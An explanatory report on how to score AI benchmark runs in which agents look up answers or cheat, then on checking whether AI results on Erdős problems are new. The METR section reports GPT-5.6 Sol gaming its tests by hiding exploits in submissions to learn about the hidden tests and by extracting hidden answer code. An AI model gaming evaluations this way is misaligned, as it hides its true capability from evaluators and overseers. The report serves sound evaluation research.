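In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 100 bug repairs and passes 50. Reviewers find that it copied a published solution in 12 of the 50 passes. The evaluator then reruns those 12 tasks offline, and the agent solves 5.

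| Treatment of the 12 runs | Calculation | Score | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 50 of 100 | 50% | How often does the agent deliver a working repair if it may copy? |
| Count as failures | 38 of 100 | 38% | How often does it deliver its own repair when it could have copied? |
| Discard | 38 of 88 | 43.2% | How often does it succeed on the tasks where it didn't copy? |
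| Repeat with the leak closed | 38 + 5 of 100 | 43% | Roughly how often could it repair a bug with no fix within reach? |

The first two scores differ by the share of tasks that the agent passed by copying, which is 12 points here. The other two always fall within that range. When copying is rare, the choice of score hardly matters. For example, the two lookups that CAISI found in o3's runs on SWE-bench Verified could not have changed its score by more than 0.4 points, however they were scored.

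The 50% figure is right for an employer who doesn't object to copying, if the employer's own bugs have published fixes about as often as the benchmark's. The copied solutions must also come from sources that exist outside the test. If 3 of the 12 solutions came from the benchmark's patch file, the employer should exclude them, which lowers the score to 47%.

The 38% figure would suit a company that cannot accept copied code, perhaps for licensing reasons, and would have to discard those 12 repairs. It probably underestimates the agent's skill, because it assumes that the agent could not have solved any of the 12 tasks by itself. That assumption can be badly wrong. It would have been wrong for GPT-5.4, which had far more clean passes in Dreadnode's tests once the prompt banned cheating.

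The 43% is the best of the four figures for a claim about unaided repair, but it combines 38 passes earned with web access and 5 earned without it. Some of the 38 may have depended on documentation that an offline agent wouldn't have, so a full offline run could score lower. The agent might also, by chance, solve 3 or 7 of the 12 tasks on another day, so repeating each task several times would give a steadier figure.

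Also, if the evaluator repeats only the passes, the repeat can lower the score but not raise it. Suppose the agent searched for a fix in 8 of its failed runs, found nothing and ran out of time. With the leak closed, it might have spent that time on the repair. If it solved 2 of those 8 on a second attempt, the score would be 45%.

Anthropic used the fourth treatment when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score. The rerun lowered the score by about 0.25 points. Counting all 11 flagged answers as failures would have lowered it by about 0.9 points, and discarding them would have lowered it by about 0.1. A reader would draw the same conclusion from any of these scores.

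At the other extreme, the unnamed model in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* copied solutions to 351 tasks but solved 237 of them once GitHub was blocked. If every copied solution passed and the model attempted all 731 tasks in the original benchmark, counting the copies as failures would lower its score by 48 percentage points, whereas repeating those tasks with GitHub blocked would lower it by about 16.

### How discarding can bias the result

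Discarding a flagged run gives the agent neither credit nor blame, but the resulting score represents the whole benchmark only if the discarded tasks are about as hard as the rest. In the invented example, they are. The agent solved 41.7% of the 12 discarded tasks offline and 43.2% of the other 88, so the last two scores in the table nearly match.

An agent that looks for a published fix only when it is stuck will copy mostly on hard tasks. If it could solve only 1 of the 12 tasks offline, the rerun score would be 39%. An agent that always checks for a fix before starting will also copy on easy tasks, and it might solve 11 of the 12 offline, for a rerun score of 49%. The discard score is 43.2% in both cases because it excludes the 12 tasks.

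The same point holds for any numbers. Let *N* be the number of tasks, *c* the number of clean passes, *f* the number of copied passes, and *r* the number of copied tasks that the agent solves unaided on a rerun. The discard score is *c*/(*N* − *f*) and the rerun score is (*c* + *r*)/*N*. The discard score is higher whenever *c*/(*N* − *f*) is greater than *r*/*f*, that is, whenever the agent's pass rate is higher on the tasks the evaluator kept than on the rerun of the tasks the evaluator dropped.

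Leaving out the tasks on which an agent copied can put two agents in the wrong order. Suppose a second agent never copies, solves the same 38 tasks as the first agent plus 2 of the 12 on which the first agent copied, and scores 40%. It ranks lower despite solving more tasks itself, because the first agent's 43.2% leaves out the 12 hard tasks. The evaluator can avoid this by dropping the same tasks for both agents, although the second agent then gets no credit for its two extra solutions.

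Evaluators who discard runs also have to decide whether to discard failures. If reviewers flagged the 8 failed runs that contained a search, and the evaluator dropped those as well as the 12 copied passes, the score would rise by more than 4 points, to 38 of 80 (47.5%), even though those searches didn't help the agent.

Dropping attempts can distort the human side of a comparison too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the measure, which rates AI models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. The original analysis averaged only the times of people who succeeded. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' results by 28% to 47%.

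CAISI suggests that evaluators discard the affected runs when violations are rare, and add a check to the scoring system that marks those runs as failures when violations are common. Discarding a few runs is safe because it can't bias a score much. Marking runs as failures prevents agents from gaining by ignoring the rules, but if an evaluator wants to know what an agent could do unaided, the case for paying for a rerun is strongest when violations are common.

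### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR is a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a programmer two hours. It usually succeeds on shorter tasks and fails on longer ones.

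In June 2026, METR (2026) published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate of cheating that it detected was higher than for any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR scored the results under three treatments:

- With cheating attempts as failures, its standard method, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- With cheating attempts discarded, it was about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
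- With cheating attempts as successes, it was over 270 hours.

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A scoring decision therefore determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol appeared far ahead of its competitors or slightly behind the best of them.

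#### What METR counted as cheating

METR defines cheating on its tasks as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. The definition covers both gaming the grader and looking up answers when the task forbids it.

METR does not give the share of each, but it describes two examples. In one, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Both resemble an agent opening a benchmark's patch file, because the model got information that the evaluator had tried to keep from it. However, the information came from the test environment, not the web, so the three figures are good evidence of how much the treatment of cheating can matter, but not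 of how much web search inflates scores.

#### Why none of the figures is robust

A few long tasks largely determine a high time horizon. To find the point at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks hard enough that the model often fails. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If cheating turns failures on such tasks into successes, the model may succeed more than half the time even on the suite's longest tasks. METR then has to extrapolate beyond them, and it says 270 hours is well outside the range in which its suite is reliable.

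Discarding the attempts that involved cheating did not solve the problem, because it left no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The 11.3 hours could be too low, if the model could have solved some of the long tasks honestly, but it could also be too high, because reviewers may have missed some cheating, so it isn't a reliable minimum. METR says the measurement depends heavily on how it detects and scores cheating, and that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

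Some of the uncertainty has nothing to do with cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because that model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects the limited number of tasks and runs, but not the choice of how to count them. The interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40, so it doesn't include the 71 hours that METR got by discarding the same attempts.

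METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Relying on this evidence is reasonable when the main test fails, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, so the conclusion is less independent than one based on a sound measurement would have been.

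METR did not report the fourth treatment, a rerun with the loopholes closed. That would have been the most direct test of whether the model could solve the long tasks honestly, although a model that finds one loophole may well find another.

METR has since changed its tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented an update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Longer tasks should make high estimates steadier, but evaluators who find cheating on them will face the same choice about how to score those runs.

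### What is fair to the agents

Suppose two agents are equally skilled and would each solve 43 of the 100 bugs offline. The prompt says nothing about the web. The first agent assumes published fixes are off limits and passes 43 tasks. The second copies 12 fixes and passes 50, as in the invented example. If copying counts as success, the second agent wins 50% to 43%, only because it ignored a rule nobody stated. If copying counts as failure, it loses 38% to 43%, although it is just as skilled. After a rerun, both score 43%.

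Some people would accept the second result. They could argue that an agent is worse if it can't recognise the unstated expectations that Phan and colleagues describe. In a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI reports a tendency of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, attributing some of the model's misbehavior to "interpreting user instructions too permissively". An employer would want to know about this tendency before giving the model access to company systems.

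The argument is stronger for some lookups than for others. No reasonable reading of a repair task permits an agent to break into the test environment for the answers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Copying a published fix from the open web is easier to defend, particularly if the evaluator has given the agent a search tool. A user might want the agent to do that, and an agent that guesses wrongly about an evaluator's unstated purpose hasn't shown poor judgment. A zero is fair in such cases only if the prompt contained the rule against copying.

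Even with a stated rule, a model that gets a zero for copying may still have the ability being tested. An exam board gives a student zero for copying to discourage it in future, not to measure what the student knows. A model doesn't learn from its score unless its developer trains on it, so a zero can deter copying only by influencing the developer. That influence may be worth having, because if copied fixes earn full credit, a developer that trains a model not to copy will see its benchmark scores fall.

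However, counting cheating as failure can understate a model's capability, which can be dangerous when the score is meant to warn of harm. METR's standard treatment gave the lowest of its three estimates. If a government or developer tightens its safeguards only above a certain level of capability, a model that cheats often could score below that level even if it has the skills to exceed it.

The simplest way to avoid this is to report ability and conduct separately. The second agent's result would then be 43% after the rerun, with 12 copied fixes and no rule against copying. If the prompt had forbidden copying, the 12 violations would count against the agent's reliability, but nobody would mistake them for 12 bugs it couldn't repair.

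### Pairing scores from different access conditions

A score is also hard to interpret unless readers know what the agent could access. For example, CAISI could not have known from other evaluators' SWE-bench Verified scores alone that those evaluators had run the benchmark without internet access.

In Jain's results for SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max led Composer 2.5 by 12 points when both had access to the web and project history, and by 19 when neither did. But Composer scored 74.7% with access and Opus scored 73.0% without it, so someone who saw only those two numbers would think Composer was slightly better.

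CAISI therefore wants benchmark developers to specify in their documentation whether agents should have internet access and which rules belong in the prompt. If the specification is public, other researchers can propose changes when someone finds a new loophole. A single specification makes scores comparable, but it supports only one kind of claim. An evaluator who wants to make a different claim has to depart from it and say so.

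A pair of scores, one with outside tools and one without, serves more readers than a single score. On the biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Tongyi Deep Research scored 15.4% without the web and 24.8% with it. Readers interested in what the model knows can use the first number, and those who want a research assistant can use the second.

Comparing the two runs shows the effect of search only if they differ in nothing else. "With tools" often means that a model can run code as well as search the web, and code could help a lot on questions that need calculation. If the evaluator adds both tools at once, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from search. A third run with code but no web access would separate the two effects. The model version, the prompt and the amount of computation also need to stay the same.

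A pair can't replace a review of flagged runs, because the difference between the two scores includes copied answers as well as honest research.

### What a report should state

Readers need six pieces of information to judge a result that lookup may have affected. The table shows how an evaluator could report them for the invented test of 100 bugs, assuming the prompt forbade using existing fixes.

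| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | How well the agent repairs bugs in Python libraries without copying a fix. The bugs are old, so the model may remember some fixes from training. |
| Access condition | Open web and current package registry; project history removed after the version under repair. |
| Rules | Documentation and general discussions allowed, existing fixes forbidden; full prompt attached. |
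| Review method | A language model screened all 100 transcripts. Two people read every flagged run and 30 others. |
| Flagged runs | 12 passes that copied a fix and 8 failures that searched for one, with the source used in each. |
| Scores | 43% after repeating the 12 copied tasks offline; 50% as graded; 38% with copied fixes as failures. |

The claim comes first because it determines which score to headline, in this case the 43%. An evaluator interested in everyday maintenance would run the test without the ban on existing fixes and lead with the score as graded. Readers with a different question can use the other scores, which also show how much the result depends on the treatment of flagged runs. One number is enough for most purposes if the scores are as close as Anthropic's were on BrowseComp, but if they are as far apart as METR's, the evaluator should say that the test did not produce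 a usable measurement.

The report also needs a margin of error. With 100 tasks, a score of 43% has a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 53%, which includes all four scores in the example. The differences between those scores aren't due to chance, however, because all four treatments use the same 50 passes. The evaluator therefore has to report the interval and the alternative scores separately.

Evaluators should decide how to treat flagged runs in the headline score before they see any results. Otherwise a developer could try all four treatments and publish the most flattering score, and the choice would look like a technical detail. Evaluators can prevent this by committing in advance to a rule such as "we will repeat every task on which the agent copied a fix, once, offline."

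#### Official guidance

The US government has begun to write down such practices. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers benchmark tests of language models and agents, on 30 January 2026. CAISI accepted comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, but CAISI also invited comments from people who use the results, such as buyers of AI systems.

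*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises a draft in three parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. According to the draft, evaluators should first document what they want to measure and how they will use the result. The draft describes internet access as a particularly consequential decision because it can introduce contamination, and it includes safeguards against models that search for answers online. Evaluators should also report their uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. This advice matches several rows of the table above, especially the claim and the access condition.

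Later in 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance builds on the initial public draft of AI 800-2 and still directs readers to it. It lists searching for benchmark answers online among the ways a model can score highly without genuinely solving a task. It recommends that evaluators who find such a problem document it, consider whether to rerun the affected part of the evaluation, and record what they did.

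Under the Network's guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of each run, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. These records let someone who disagrees with how flagged runs were treated recalculate the score. The guidance does not specify whether a run with a looked-up answer should count as a failure when the evaluator can't repeat the run. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators have to justify their scoring of such runs.

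An outside evaluator should also disclose who could have changed the report. METR begins its post on GPT-5.6 Sol by explaining that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

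## Checking whether a claimed new result was already published

When an AI system seems to have solved an open problem in mathematics, evaluators have no stored solution to compare with its answer, and an earlier proof may exist in a paper that hardly anyone has read. Copying is therefore harder to detect than with a bug fix, where evaluators know where to look for the original. Searching for such papers is normal research practice, so a system that finds one has done useful work. The result is misleading only if someone presents the old proof as new.

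### The Erdős problems episode of October 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed well over a thousand problems in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023 and marks each one as open or solved.

In 2025 another mathematician, Mehtaab Sawhney, typed one of the open problems into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he then contacted Mark Sellke, who was on leave from an academic post to work at OpenAI. They had GPT-5 search for earlier solutions to every problem listed as open, and it found solutions to ten.

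eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the news grew. Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and had made "significant partial progress" on eleven others. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which he hadn't known about. According to The Decoder, "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. Part of the confusion came from the phrase "found solutions", which can describe either a search or a proof. The partial progress was also other people's work. In their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke list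 it as progress in the existing literature, on ten problems rather than eleven.

The search was still valuable, because mathematicians waste time on problems that are already solved. As a graduate student, Sawhney worked for a while on problem 490 and recommended it to other students. He later found a solution in a 1976 paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős", a title that could fit hundreds of papers. The Decoder reports that Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, considered such tedious work the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. The inflated claim also drew attention away from GPT-5's smaller but real contribution to problem 848. GPT-5 produced a new idea, which Sawhney and Sellke combined with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site to settle the problem.

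### Sorting the contributions

After the episode, Bloom's site drew much more attention, and Tao started a public wiki that records AI's contributions to each problem. According to an extract from a Scientific American article, reproduced by HumanProgress and citing Tao's page, AI had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October. Most of that help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model had proved something new with little human input.

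The most detailed accounting comes from Google DeepMind. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe running a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human reviewers found 12 of these too ambiguous to judge, 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. That left 13, which the team sorted into four categories at the end of January 2026:

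| Category | What Aletheia did | Count | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature identification | Found that somebody had already published a solution | 5 | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |
| Independent rediscovery | Wrote a correct solution; people later found an earlier one | 3 | 397, 659, 1089 |
| Partial solution | Gave the first known answer to one part of a problem | 3 | 654, 935, 1040 |
| Autonomous resolution | Gave the first known full solution | 2 | 652, 1051 |

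So at most five of the 13 were new, and the team's experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself. The number of apparently new results had been nine, but it fell as the team checked the literature and showed the solutions to outside experts. None of the drop was due to mathematical errors. The number may have fallen again, because Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) credits the same project with four new solutions and nine old ones.

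The rediscoveries show why an evaluator can't rely on a problem's "open" label. The project found earlier solutions to only eight of the 700 problems, or about 1%, but to three of the eight that Aletheia answered with an argument of its own. These numbers are small, and nobody checked the unanswered problems as carefully. Still, the difference makes sense, because a problem easy enough for the system may also have been easy for somebody decades ago. Problem 1089, for example, had been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

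Labels can also change within hours. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and a friend had solved problem 333 with a language model, and claimed that this was the first fully autonomous solution of its kind. Later that day another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728. Tao wrote that, to the best of the community's knowledge, this result was not in the literature, although people had found similar results with similar proofs.

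Feng and colleagues also counted the work of other groups. Their list for the end of January has eight problems that language models had fully solved without human help and three that they had partly solved. One of the eight is problem 281, which the same paper describes as redundant with the literature, so seven is the safer count. Bloom's site had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August 2026, but these totals don't show how many problems AI solved, because "solved" there covers human proofs, AI proofs and rediscovered papers.

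### FrontierMath Erdős

These counts don't give a reliable success rate, since few people report the problems their systems failed to solve. In September 2026, Epoch AI released a benchmark meant to provide one. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Any solution had to be good enough for a high-level journal if a human had produced it.

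The agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI had published the model's prices. The prices turned out to be about twice what Epoch AI had assumed, so it withdrew credit for a disproof that had cost $405.

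The agent has no network access, but it can read an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from the preprint server arXiv, none later than 2022. A reviewer can search the same collection for anything the agent might have used. Another Epoch AI benchmark of unsolved problems gives models a web search tool, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). That benchmark's main chart includes a solution only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

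GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which don't count towards the score, Astra resolved three more, including problem 1, which Erdős had posed by 1931. Across all attempts, the five results cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

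#### How it guards against earlier solutions

The main protection against counting an already published result as new is the choice of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom rely on Bloom's knowledge of the problems and on the fact that other mathematicians have paid attention to most of them. They don't describe a separate literature search for each conjecture. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) argues that nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then can't have learned one.

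A problem that nobody involved knows how to solve may still have a published solution, which an offline agent could have seen in training. Nobody involved knew a solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning, though one had been in print since 1977. But problem 333 was obscure, while specialists have published partial results on most of the 68 for decades and would probably have noticed a complete proof. The risk is therefore much smaller for the 68 than for Bloom's whole list, though it isn't zero.

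Comparing a model's repeated attempts at a problem gives some further evidence of whether it recalled a published proof. A model that had memorised one proof would be more likely to keep producing it. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's four proofs of problem 126 contain three different arguments, and that its six disproofs of problem 74 also contain three. The two disproofs of problem 1 appear to be essentially the same, which could mean either that the model recalled something or that the problem has one natural solution.

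New solutions will gradually make the benchmark less useful for testing new models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them through a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. None of the models tested by then had training data from after June 2026, so their training predates the solutions. When testing a later model, Epoch AI can drop every conjecture solved before that model's training ended and compare all models on the rest.

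### What an evaluator should check

Before the run, an evaluator who wants to claim that a system proved something new has to establish exactly what the problem means. Aletheia's 50 correct but meaningless answers came from ambiguous definitions and from errors in the website or in Erdős's own papers. A specialist can catch some of these problems in advance, but Lean can't, because it accepts a valid proof even when the problem is badly stated.

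Next, a specialist and an AI system other than the agent under test search the literature, so that the agent doesn't see what they find. They have to allow for other names for the same idea. Another section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes how Nikita Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 an unpublished theorem from work on statistics. The model connected it to a paper from 2000 on optimisation with several competing goals, which studied almost the same object under a different name. That paper didn't contain the theorem, but a search for the statistical terms would probably have missed the paper. If the search finds a solution, the problem can still be used to test literature search.

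After the run, a reviewer reads the transcript to find where the decisive idea first appears and checks whether the agent had already opened a source containing it. Feng and colleagues did this for the three rediscovered solutions and saw no sign that Aletheia had copied them. Sources outside journals count too. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to problem 205 resembles an informal argument that a commenter had posted on the problem's discussion page. The reviewer also checks the prompts, since a person may have supplied the idea.

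A transcript that shows no lookup doesn't rule out that the model remembered the result from its training data. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for a model that reproduces an argument from its training data without attribution. The evaluator therefore has to search the literature again after the proof is finished. This second search is usually better than the first because the evaluator can look for new things, such as the proof's key lemma or a more general theorem that would imply the result. The search should include unlikely sources, since Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team.

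The last step is to ask experts what the system added. Asking for the closest earlier result and how the new one differs from it is more useful than asking only whether the result is new, which experts may answer from memory. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems whose solutions the contributors have kept unpublished, two or three referees read each of 39 submissions and assessed its novelty and the accuracy of its citations as well as the mathematics.

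This investigation took the DeepMind team longer than any other part of the project. An evaluator can reduce the work by doing the second search and the expert review only for problems the system solved. Even then, the claim should include a date, as in "we found no earlier proof as of 1 September 2026", because a later reader may find an earlier proof. For this reason, Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

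### Proofs assembled from published results

Some proofs pass all of these checks but still contain little that is new. An agent might search the literature, find a lemma in one paper and a theorem in another, and combine them to settle a conjecture that had no published solution.

Human mathematicians routinely combine known results, and they cite the work they use. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that solutions to open problems often rearrange known ideas, and that a famous problem may fall to a small change in an existing method that everyone had missed. They describe a spectrum that starts with a model reproducing a proof from its training data. Further along, the model recombines known techniques in a way that can count as real research.

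Aletheia's answer to problem 652 is a fairly weak example of a new result because, although it was the first known solution, it follows immediately from published results. The strongest example so far is the unit distance problem, in which Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved his 1946 conjecture with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field. According to Quanta Magazine, Tim Gowers of Cambridge wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation".

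The tools in that proof already existed. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, one mathematician says experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent checking the model's. Daniel Litt suggests that the model "got lucky" in finding a case that experts had tried and missed. Both comments may be right, but they concern how hard the problem was, not whether the model looked up its answer, and many admired human proofs also seem straightforward afterwards.

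Using published lemmas shouldn't count as contamination in a test of solving new problems. A mathematician working on the conjecture would have had the same lemmas, and the missing part was how to combine them. Solving Problem 652 deserves less credit than solving the unit distance problem because so little was missing.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can invent the theory for itself needs a different test. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a proposal by the mathematician Peter Sarnak to ask a theorem prover to decide the Ramanujan conjecture, a problem in number theory, using only its elementary statement and no outside theory. Failure would be weak evidence about the system's value to a working mathematician, who never has to start from nothing.

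Assembled proofs also need proper credit. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) quotes a recommendation from the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics, that authors actively try to find the sources behind an AI-assisted result and say so if they can't. Tao adds that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it with correct attributions. By that standard, a benchmark can record a solution long before anyone is ready to publish it. Bloom considers Astra's proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five and expects that it will take some time to work out how the proof relates to the substantial earlier research on the problem.
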